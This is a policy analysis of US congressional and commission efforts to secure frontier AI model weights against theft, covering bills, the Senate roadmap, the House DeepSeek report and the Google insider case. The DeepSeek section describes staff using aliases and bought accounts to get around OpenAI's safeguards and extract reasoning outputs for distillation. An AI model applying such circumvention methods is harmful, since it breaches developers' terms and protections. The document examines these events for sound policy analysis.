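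Small developers can also have valuable weights. If Larch had spent $100 million on its model and little on anything else, it would have to report a theft but would not need a security plan. A large developer's auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan, but only very large developers would need an outside opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report that someone had accessed, changed or removed its model weights without authorisation. The 72 hours would start once the company had enough facts to reasonably believe this had happened, which might take months at a company with poor monitoring. The report would be confidential, which should reduce the fear of embarrassment that may have kept some companies from reporting. OpenAI would probably not have had to report its 2023 intrusion, because the hacker reportedly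 did not reach its models.

The sponsors also found a reasonable way to keep security details from attackers. A developer could redact sensitive passages in its published reports but would have to explain why and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. It could also require its auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and tie the order to specific security measures. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so the Secretary could in principle order a company to fix a dangerous security flaw before using the model again. Such orders would be rare, because the Secretary would first have to find an impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

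Obernolte's bill deals poorly with its computing threshold becoming outdated. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations without a new law, but could not lower it. Raising it would help exempt companies from the rules as large training runs became common. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, the under secretary could not bring those models back under the security rules.

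In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, links his effort to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Containment normally means stopping a model from acting outside its limits, which requires some of the same network controls as preventing model theft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

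That same week, news emerged of a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a general obligation to act with reasonable caution. It could apply to a company that left its weights exposed, but a court might have to decide what reasonable caution required, probably only after a theft.

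California's frontier AI law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would therefore probably displace California's rule. Developers would face a stricter federal duty instead if Commerce wrote strong regulations. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of provisions that would let more protective state laws stand.

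## Lab security in the 2024 Senate roadmap and House task force report

In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three colleagues addressed a proposal for model weight security standards to a Senate working group run by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, with Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The group released its own roadmap a month later. The roadmap did not mention weights or theft, but it suggested that Congress might one day treat a very dangerous model as a state secret. That December, a House task force published a much longer report, which warned against burdening developers without clear evidence of risk.

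### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer's group started with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. The third was the first classified briefing for all senators devoted only to AI, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). Between September and December, the group held nine AI Insight Forums on six days, and more than 150 experts took part. The group's four senators moderated the forums and invited all their colleagues.

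The forums took place behind closed doors, as Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported. The senators wanted experts to challenge each other candidly, and privacy probably helped. An executive might admit a security weakness there that he would not describe in public. But the public has only the participants' written statements and the senators' short summaries, so outsiders can't check what the experts said about theft, if anything.

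Theft of AI models by a foreign state could have come up at either of two forums on 6 December, one on the risks of AI and one on national security, but the guest lists made a good discussion of it less likely. At the national security forum, senators discussed foreign adversaries without most of the companies whose models those adversaries would want to steal. The 21 guests included a Microsoft executive, the heads of the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril, and a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was listed. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, attended the forum on risk, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

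Guests could submit written statements of up to five pages. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of very capable future AI. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, drew partly on what he had told Blumenthal's subcommittee in July. Hannas and Chang (2023), two Georgetown analysts who monitor threats from Chinese AI, discussed how to reduce risk, the long-term harm AI might do and the government's role in safety and national security in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*.

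The senators' summaries do not mention theft. They wrote that guests at the forum on risk disagreed widely about catastrophic dangers but mostly agreed that more research was needed. At the national security forum, guests agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of its adversaries and that this would take heavy investment. They described China as spending heavily on AI and pursuing it aggressively. Each summary is only a paragraph long, so theft may well have come up but been left out.

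Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, spoke of "safety and security controls" at the end of the forum on risk. He thought competition among open-source developers could help improve those controls, provided that the leading companies changed how they built their models. He seems to have meant safeguards inside AI systems, since open-source developers can help design those but can't do much to stop someone from copying a file from OpenAI's servers.

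### The missing words

The working group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. About 16 of its 31 pages contain recommendations, and most of the rest list the forums' guests. The roadmap does not contain the words "weights", "theft", "steal", "exfiltration" (the secret removal of data), "insider" or "espionage". "Export control" or "export controls" appears three times, and "exported" once, in a passage about trade in digital goods.

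A word count can miss an idea expressed in other words. The senators did mention "model parameters", roughly another name for weights, but only as a measure of a model's size. They also wanted the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department to help developers stop their models from "inadvertently leaking" classified information. That is a security problem, but it involves secrets revealed in a model's answers rather than theft of the model itself.

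Two other passages come closer to addressing theft. The senators asked committees to consider threats to "research security and intellectual property" when setting up AI research institutes with allied countries. They also wanted the government to protect companies against the forced transfer of American technology, which usually means a foreign government demanding know-how in exchange for market access. Unlike a company whose weights are stolen, a company facing such a demand knows what it would give up and can refuse, though it then loses access to the market.

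Ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission. Amodei had asked a Senate subcommittee for security standards ten months earlier, and the Romney group had proposed the same idea to the working group in writing.

### Treating a model as classified

The passage most relevant to theft is on the last page of recommendations. The senators encouraged committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system, "if acquired by an adversary", would threaten national security so gravely that the government should consider it classified. They suggested borrowing from the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data.

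Restricted Data is the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the material that fuels them. The government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, but nuclear weapons information can count as Restricted Data even if a private person works it out without government help. The senators probably chose this example because private companies build frontier models mostly with their own money.

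Suppose government testers find that the newest model from the imaginary company Larch can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. If the government handled the model's weights like a nuclear secret, Larch would have to move them to a network with no internet connection, and only staff with security clearances could work on them. Many of Larch's engineers would wait months for a clearance, and most of those who are not American citizens would never get one. These restrictions would come close to the isolated storage in RAND's SL5 and would be stricter than anything in the Romney group's framework.

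But Larch would also have to take the classified model off its website, because the model's answers to anonymous customers might contain the secrets the government wanted to protect. Larch would then lose the income that was supposed to pay for training, unless the government became its customer. A rule this costly makes the most sense for models that a company has not released and does not plan to release in that form, which may also be the models most worth stealing.

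Nuclear secrets are also an imperfect comparison because they stay sensitive for much longer. A weapon design from the 1950s is still dangerous today, whereas a frontier model may be ordinary within two years. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, classifying Larch's file protects very little and prevents Larch's engineers from accessing it. A workable framework would need a quick way to lift the restrictions, but governments have generally found it easier to classify things than to declassify them.

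The senators did not discuss any of this. They wrote one sentence, in which they asked only for a framework for making the decision. A committee would have had to write that framework, Congress to pass it, and an agency to apply it to a particular model before any company had to guard its weights differently.

Still, this was the only place where the senators described a model in an adversary's hands as a danger in itself. They did not specify how the adversary would get it, so their wording covers purchase and download as well as theft. That breadth is sensible if the concern is what a hostile state could do with the model, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because each route needs a different one.

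### Export controls

Just before the passage on classification, the senators in the working group encouraged committees to work out whether and when the government should control exports of powerful AI systems. Eight months earlier, in September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed using export controls to keep advanced models away from hostile countries.

Some caution about export controls on model weights was reasonable, because such controls work best on things that are hard to make and easy to count, such as advanced chips, and a model is a file that anyone can copy. Controlling weights would also raise the awkward question of whether an American company could still publish a model openly, since people in every country could download it.

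Export controls might help against insiders, though not against hackers. American rules generally treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. If the government put Larch's weights under export control, the company might need a licence before an engineer from China could open the file in its own office. Larch would at least have to keep a list of who had access, which would be an improvement on what Saunders later described at OpenAI.

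The other two mentions of export controls concern the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces them. The senators wanted money for the bureau's computers, data analysis and staff. They also wanted committees to investigate whether the bureau needed new powers over AI and whether building security mechanisms into advanced chips was feasible. Such mechanisms might make smuggled chips easier to trace but would not protect a model's weights file.

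### Security standards and an information centre

Two recommendations elsewhere in the roadmap could also have led to better protection. In a long list of ways to assess risk, the senators asked committees to support "physical and cyber security standards". The list also included red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws.

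The phrase is broad enough to include guards at a data centre and limits on who can copy a model, but in context it could just as easily refer to making a chatbot harder to trick. The senators did not say what the standards should protect or whether companies would have to follow them. This gave a committee very little guidance compared with the Romney group's request for standards against the theft and early release of weights.

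The senators' more practical idea was to encourage such standards through government purchasing. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to meet a security standard even if no law requires it to. Congress applied this approach to the Pentagon in the defence law of December 2025. The approach has limits, because a developer that earns most of its money from consumers can decide that government business isn't worth the trouble.

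The senators also asked committees to explore whether AI needed its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Companies in other industries already use such centres to warn one another about attacks. If hackers sent Larch's engineers a convincing fake login page, Larch could report it and its competitors could block the same page the next day. Without a centre, each company may have to discover the attack for itself, because companies don't usually tell rivals about their own failures.

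The working group said the centre would link AI companies with the government and help monitor AI risks. The centre might have reduced the uncertainty about reporting intrusions that Mark Warner had described to President Biden. It would probably have made less difference to the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, because the company's executives had not considered the intrusion a threat to national security, and a voluntary centre could not have made them report it.

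### Which kind of security the senators meant

The senators used "security" to mean at least three things: preventing the theft of AI, using AI to defend the country, and protecting people's personal data. Defence gets the most attention. The roadmap lists twelve priorities for defence spending on AI, including supercomputers for the Pentagon, better military logistics and trustworthy software for autonomous weapons platforms. None of the twelve would fund the protection of a private company's models. The senators also wanted legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities", which concerns the government's use of AI for hacking and cyber defence.

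The senators firmly supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover, including data security. Such a law might have required a hospital or a chatbot company to guard its customers' records better. Those records can sit in the same data centre as a model's weights, so some of the same security measures would protect both. But a company could keep its customers' data safe while hundreds of engineers were able to copy the model.

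The language on protection against theft was the most tentative of the three. The senators asked committees to "explore whether there is a need" for an information centre and to work out "when, or if" to control exports. They were much more definite about money, and wanted government spending on AI outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year, a figure from an earlier national commission.

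That emphasis is understandable in a document about innovation. More research funding might improve security, but spending more to build valuable models also increases what a thief can gain. The senators included security among the research topics that new money should support, though they did not connect that research to the risk of theft.

### Leaving the choices to committees

The roadmap got a poor reception outside industry. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, found some praise from companies, including IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. An obvious complaint is that after a year of briefings and forums, the senators had left the difficult decisions to others. Before the last forums, Axios had reported hopes that the sessions would lay the groundwork for significant legislation in 2024.

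The senators wrote that their aim had always been to complement the usual work of committees, and that AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. In remarks reported by CIO Dive, Schumer told the Senate that "Congress can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today" and presented the roadmap as a foundation. Heinrich said it was time for the Senate to act on the recommendations, according to the press release reproduced in Giant FM's *Following Historic AI Insight Forums Over the Past Year*.

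This is a fair description of how the Senate works. A working group cannot send a bill to the floor, and a committee that has dealt with export controls for decades will probably write a better export control law than four senators with a general interest in AI. A detailed plan from the majority leader might also have annoyed the committee chairs whose help he needed.

The answer is less convincing for model theft. Depending on the remedy, a security bill could go to the Senate committee on commerce, banking (which handles export controls), intelligence, armed services, the judiciary or homeland security. The roadmap assigns its security recommendations to "the relevant committees" without naming any, though Schumer was in a better position than anyone to choose one. When six chairs can each reasonably assume that the job belongs to another, it is quite likely that none will do it.

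The senators were specific in places. They asked the Appropriations Committee by name for money and cited six pending bills, in whole or in part, on subjects such as research computing, small businesses and workforce statistics. They cited no bill to protect models from theft. They could have pointed to the Romney framework as a starting point without endorsing it.

The Congress also had less than eight months left to act when the roadmap came out, and an election fell within that time. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Schumer lost control of its agenda in January 2025.

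### The House task force

The House had its own AI task force, chaired by Jay Obernolte, with Ted Lieu, a Democrat and fellow Californian, as co-chair. It released its report on 17 December 2024. The report has more than 250 pages, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The task force's job was to set out the regulatory standards and congressional action that AI needed, and its proposals focused on the global race for leadership in AI, according to Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*.

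The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, welcomed the report and said that guardrails were needed "to prevent bad actors from exploiting this transformative technology" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024)). The term "bad actors" covers both thieves who copy a model and fraudsters who use one through an ordinary account.

The House task force members were more specific about open and closed models. According to Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024), they thought Congress should monitor the risks of open-source models and focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. They also wrote that Congress "should not seek to impose undue burdens on developers" without "clear, demonstrable risk".

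This was sensible advice about open models. Restricting what developers may publish immediately burdens researchers and small companies, and the benefit depends on how dangerous the models are. But a duty to guard unpublished weights takes nothing away from open-source developers, since it applies only to files that a company has already decided not to publish.

How the principle applies to theft is less clear. By December 2024 nobody had publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights, so a member who wanted to see harm first could reasonably have opposed a security law. But a developer cannot recall a stolen model, so a law passed after the first serious theft would come too late to protect that model.

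However, the members wrote "risk", and there was decent evidence of risk. RAND had found that most of the attack methods it identified were already in use somewhere, and Saunders had described weak access controls at OpenAI. Amodei also wanted security standards mainly because of a physical threat, biological weapons. On this reading, the task force's principle would allow a security law if the burden was proportionate, and requiring a company worth billions to limit who can copy its most valuable file does not seem an undue burden.

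The Romney group introduced its bill to make developers protect their model weights two days after the House report. The report and the bill had little chance to influence each other, and the Congress ended on 3 January.

### What later bills did with these ideas

Several later measures resemble the roadmap's suggestions, but the roadmap may not have inspired them. The Romney group, for instance, had published its plan for security standards before the roadmap.

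| The roadmap's suggestion | A later bill with a similar aim | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Support physical and cyber security standards | Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Make developers meet standards that CISA wrote or chose |
| Decide when a model would be too dangerous in an adversary's hands | Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, September 2025 | Have the Energy Department test for the danger that an adversary could use a model as a weapon |
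| Explore a centre for sharing information | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Make developers report a theft of weights within 72 hours |

Each bill would go further than the roadmap in one respect, by placing obligations on developers. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also give the government much of the evidence it needs to decide whether to classify a model. The FRONTIER Act would only partly replace an information centre, because the government would learn about a theft but Larch's competitors might not hear about the fake login page in time to block it. Members have pursued export controls on models separately, mostly in bills aimed at China.

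The House report is more directly connected to later legislation, through Obernolte. He introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act five months after the report, and the FRONTIER Act fourteen months after that. By then he had moved from warning against undue burdens to proposing security duties for large developers.

Obernolte's bill departs from the task force's position less than it appears to. It leaves companies free to publish their model weights and reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, which is close to the task force's request for a burden that grows with the risk. The difference is that Obernolte no longer thought Congress should wait for a theft before asking the largest companies how they would prevent one.

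## Commission recommendations and the 2025 House inquiries into China and American AI

In November 2024, a month before the House task force published its report, a commission that advises on China urged Congress to fund a race to build AI at least as capable as people. It did not suggest how to stop China from stealing the resulting AI. The following April, a House committee accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying American models and called for security standards at frontier developers. Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were pursuing a Google engineer who had taken AI secrets, mostly by copying and pasting.

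### The call for a Manhattan Project

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that reported in March 2021, called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. To protect that research, its members proposed tighter export controls, closer screening of foreign investment and more help for universities in countering spying, but they gave much less attention to how private developers should guard their models.

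Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. It usually holds six hearings a year, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations, as commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

In the first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher, and the commissioners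 didn't explain which one the programme should aim for.

The commissioners suggested that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also suggested that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority for defence orders, which would require suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

Neither step concerns security, and none of the other 31 recommendations would protect a model from theft. This is a strange omission in a plan based on the Manhattan Project, which lost bomb designs to Soviet spies even though the US Army ran it under heavy secrecy. The commissioners proposed spending a great deal of public money on making American models more worth stealing, but any protection would have depended on the security rules that often come with federal contracts.

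The commission came closest to addressing model theft in recommendation 5, which would bar companies in strategic technologies from giving board seats or information rights to investors based in China. The commission argued that this would reduce corporate espionage. If a Chinese fund bought a small stake in Larch, the imaginary developer, the rule would prevent it from sitting in on board meetings and learning what Larch planned to train next. The rule is a sensible precaution, but board members don't normally have access to the weights, and it would do nothing about theft by hackers or engineers.

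Critics mostly attacked the idea of an AI race. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race based on "threadbare evidence". Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategy.

Lovely's objection matters for security too. An American crash programme to build AGI needed good security from the beginning even if China was not already racing, because the programme might persuade China to start, and stealing American models would be an obvious shortcut. If China was already racing, it had a strong motive to steal them anyway.

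Congress did not set up the programme. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interview with Kuiken and the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, found broad support in both parties for beating China but little interest in regulating the AI industry. The commissioners did not repeat the request in November 2025.

### The commission's later advice

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) has 28 entries, and again none of the public ones is about securing models. Recommendation 8 is in a classified annex and concerns competition with China in advanced technology, so it might cover model security.

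In recommendation 10, the commissioners asked for tracking technology on export-controlled chips. They also wanted to replace sales of some advanced chips with rentals, so that customers in countries such as China could use them only over the internet. Companies renting out the chips would have to check their customers' identities and report suspected military use or espionage.

A rental system could occasionally expose someone who had stolen Larch's weights but lacked chips, because the thief would have to load the weights onto a licensed company's machines. But cloud companies don't usually inspect what their customers run, and a Chinese state agency could probably find enough chips at home.

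The commissioners wanted the Department of Homeland Security to set mandatory cybersecurity standards to deal with Chinese-made robots and other autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. They also wanted a study of whether electricity companies had adopted minimum standards. It would have been a small step to ask for similar standards at companies whose models China might want to steal.

The commissioners published USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November 2026, with a chapter on China's efforts to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners were worried about American use of Chinese open-weight models. They proposed independent security checks and time-limited permits before anyone used those models in critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. They also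 wanted exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China would not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

### The case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 rivalled well-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. DeepSeek appeared to have spent far less than its American competitors, and many people in the United States suspected that it had taken a shortcut.

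On 16 April, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, published their investigation. House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) contains four main charges:

1. DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
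2. DeepSeek secretly shapes the model's answers to fit Chinese Communist Party propaganda.
3. DeepSeek very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model, "stealing from leading U.S. AI models".
4. DeepSeek appears to run its model on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the United States restricts from export to China.

The committee's third charge against DeepSeek concerns distillation, not copying model weights. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels to hide their identities. American industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" in this.

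The most specific evidence came from OpenAI, which wrote to the committee about its own review and said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs", the working that a model writes out before its answer. This working is more useful to a rival than the answer alone. A rival that has only the answer to a difficult maths problem can train its own model to repeat that answer, but if it also has the working, it can train the model to reason through similar problems in the same way.

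OpenAI also found that R1's reasoning and phrasing sometimes resembled those of its own models. It said DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI models to grade answers and to filter and rewrite training data, which would have saved DeepSeek some of the cost of having people do it. OpenAI thought DeepSeek had probably also used leading open-source models to make training data. OpenAI's terms of use ban customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

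In its executive summary, the committee called DeepSeek's conduct "unlawful" and "stealing", but it headed the detailed finding "Potential Unauthorized Distillation" and concluded there that DeepSeek had violated companies' terms of service. Violating terms of service is usually a matter for a civil lawsuit, and the committee did not explain which law made the conduct theft.

The two parties also publicised the finding differently. The Republicans' version, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on material it obtained unlawfully. The Democrats' version, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), was nearly identical but hedged that claim.

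### What OpenAI's letter could establish

OpenAI could see the accounts, payments and questions of the people using its models, so it was in a better position than anyone in Congress to know who they were. Lying would also have been a legal risk, since knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime. The letter is therefore good evidence that people at DeepSeek used OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI prohibited.

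It is much weaker evidence of how much this helped DeepSeek. OpenAI could see what its models had sent to those accounts but not what DeepSeek did with it. The resemblance between the models also has an innocent explanation, because the internet contains a lot of ChatGPT-generated text and any developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up.

The committee did not say how many questions the accounts had asked. The number matters because a few thousand answers might be useful for testing a model, whereas millions could shape how it reasons. "Dozens of accounts" is few compared with the more than 24,000 that Anthropic reported in 2026, but a few heavily used accounts can extract a great deal.

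OpenAI also had an interest in the conclusion, because R1 had embarrassed American companies and copying was a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than a new competitor catching up by itself. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek, rather than an American laboratory, was the first to reproduce the abilities of its "o-series" reasoning models. That is consistent with copying, but also with DeepSeek having very good engineers. The committee seems to have partly accepted the second explanation, because it later warned that DeepSeek's emergence showed China could still innovate rapidly.

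DeepSeek gave its own account in Nature in September 2025, though its interest in denying distillation was at least as strong as OpenAI's in alleging it. heise online's *Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of unfair practices* describes the earlier distillation claims as rumour and speculation, and says the Nature article put the cost of training at under $300,000. That figure covered only the last stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model to reason. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web data would have included some AI-generated text.

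CyberScoop found OpenAI's complaint ironic, since OpenAI and other American developers face lawsuits accusing them of taking huge amounts of protected material to train their own models. The charge of hypocrisy makes the word "stealing" harder to defend, though it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did it. OpenAI needs to explain why it may train on a novelist's books without asking but DeepSeek may not train on OpenAI's answers. The best reply is probably that DeepSeek's staff had agreed to terms that prohibited such training and then used false names.

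Later evidence has made the committee's allegation more credible. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the committee a year later that independent reporting had corroborated it, and cited further warnings from Google and Anthropic about distillation (Mahmood 2026). It now seems likely that DeepSeek made some use of OpenAI's models, though Tech Policy Press reported in 2025 that experts disagreed about the extent.

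The House Select Committee on the CCP could have asked OpenAI for account records with customers' private details removed, and had government specialists examine them. It took roughly that approach with Nvidia. In a later letter to the Commerce Department, it relied on documents it had requested from Nvidia and said they showed how much the company had helped DeepSeek improve R1. Internal records can also mislead, but Nvidia did not write these to persuade Congress.

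Even the opening claim of *DeepSeek Unmasked* relies on a company source, an unnamed American AI executive who thought the US lead over China was closer to three months than 18. Experts cited by The Cipher Brief that year estimated it at seven to ten months. An executive who wants tougher controls on Chinese competitors has a reason to make the lead sound small.

### The recommendation on lab security

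Eight of the ten recommendations under the committee's first heading were about export controls. The committee wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, controls on more chips, closer tracking of where chips end up, and rewards for people who report violations. Most of these proposals were a response to the charge about Nvidia's chips.

In Recommendation 9, the committee proposed that Congress direct an agency such as NIST, CISA or the NSA to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for frontier developers "to protect against model distillation, exfiltration, and other risks". These risks included the theft of model weights, which Amodei had warned senators about in 2023.

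The committee did not say whether developers would have to meet the standards. It did not propose the reports or fines in the Romney group's bill of December 2024, and its wording would have allowed a purely voluntary guide. Eight months later, Congress ordered something close to such a guide from the NSA.

Covering both distillation and exfiltration in one set of standards is also harder for an agency than it sounds, because the two call for different precautions. Larch might welcome the NSA's advice on guarding a model file but resent being told which paying customers to turn away.

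Recommendation 4 was one of two export control recommendations that could also have affected models. The committee wanted officials to be able to define a sensitive model by what it can do, such as helping to create weapons, instead of only by how much computing was used to train it. This would have covered the efficiently trained models that the Romney group's computing threshold would miss. The drawback is that a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, although it can count the operations beforehand.

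Recommendation 3 was much broader. The committee wanted controls on remote access to all data centres that use American chips, and to all "models trained with the use of US-origin GPUs". Most developers train on GPUs, so the recommendation would cover a large share of the world's models, including small ones that students build. The committee probably had Chinese military users in mind, but it did not limit the recommendation to them.

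Under its second heading, the committee wanted the government to monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI and to work with American companies on testing their models for safety and security. It did not ask for an investigation into whether anyone had already broken into those companies, although the New York Times had reported the intrusion at OpenAI nine months earlier.

### The trade secrets hearing of May 2025

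Three weeks later, on 7 May, a House Judiciary subcommittee considered a more traditional kind of theft in a hearing on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race" (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*). Its chair, the California Republican Darrell Issa, said that China had advanced quickly partly through stolen intellectual property, reverse engineering and getting around American export controls (The Washington Times, 2025). He also accused China of financing expensive lawsuits against American firms.

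Issa's list mixes illegal acts with reverse engineering, which is often legal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a company to take apart a product it obtained honestly and work out how it was made. A distiller could argue that querying Larch's model is similar. But the act also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a distiller who signed up under a false name would have a weaker case. Larch's bigger problem is probably that a model's answers may not count as trade secrets at all.

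None of the five witnesses came from a frontier developer, according to the witness list from House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Protecting Our Edge*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, probably came closest. She argued in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* that the government had "a critical national security interest" in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies, because these companies expected to build AI that would match and then surpass human abilities. Even if their timelines were too optimistic, she thought, AI was predictably becoming more powerful and more strategically important.

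This was a stronger argument for government involvement than the usual one about lost profits. Larch can decide how much to spend on guarding its secrets if their theft would hurt only its shareholders. But if the theft would also strengthen a foreign military, Larch will tend to spend too little, because it would bear only part of the harm.

The others came from different professions. Andersen (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicholas Andersen*, drew on his time as a senior cybersecurity official in the first Trump administration and called protecting trade secrets urgent. Mohr (2025), in *Protecting Our Edge*, represented a software trade association with more than 350 members. Villasenor (2025), in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, drew on a background in both engineering and law.

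Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began with the arrival of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision (Jensen, in *Protecting Our Edge*). Agents complicate trade secret protection because a company that lets them work on its internal documents gives attackers another system to trick.

A subcommittee on courts and intellectual property can propose longer sentences for thieves or easier ways for victims to sue. It is less suited to writing security standards for developers. Stronger trade secret law would still help Larch against a rival with American customers and property that a court could seize, but it would do little to deter a Chinese intelligence officer.

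### How Linwei Ding took Google's secrets

The subcommittee had a current example of alleged insider theft in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom federal prosecutors had charged in March 2024. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential material in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages over about a year. The pages described the AI chips Google designs, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

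Ding pasted text from Google's internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. Security software that checked for Google's original files leaving the network would have detected only new PDFs, and prosecutors said the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

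Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. After he resigned later that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his start-up. It cut off his access, searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China.

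Google had taken about 19 months from the first upload to catch him, and might have taken longer if he hadn't promoted his company in public. Google has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry, so a smaller developer would probably have done no better.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. A jury convicted him of all 14 in January 2026. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

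Ding's documents would have been far easier to smuggle out than a model. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up about six megabytes, and Larch's two-terabyte file is more than 300,000 times as large. If outbound transfers were limited to one megabyte per second, stealing Larch's weights would take 23 days, while stealing Ding's pages would take six seconds. Limits on data flow can therefore do a lot to protect weights but almost nothing to protect the know-how behind them.

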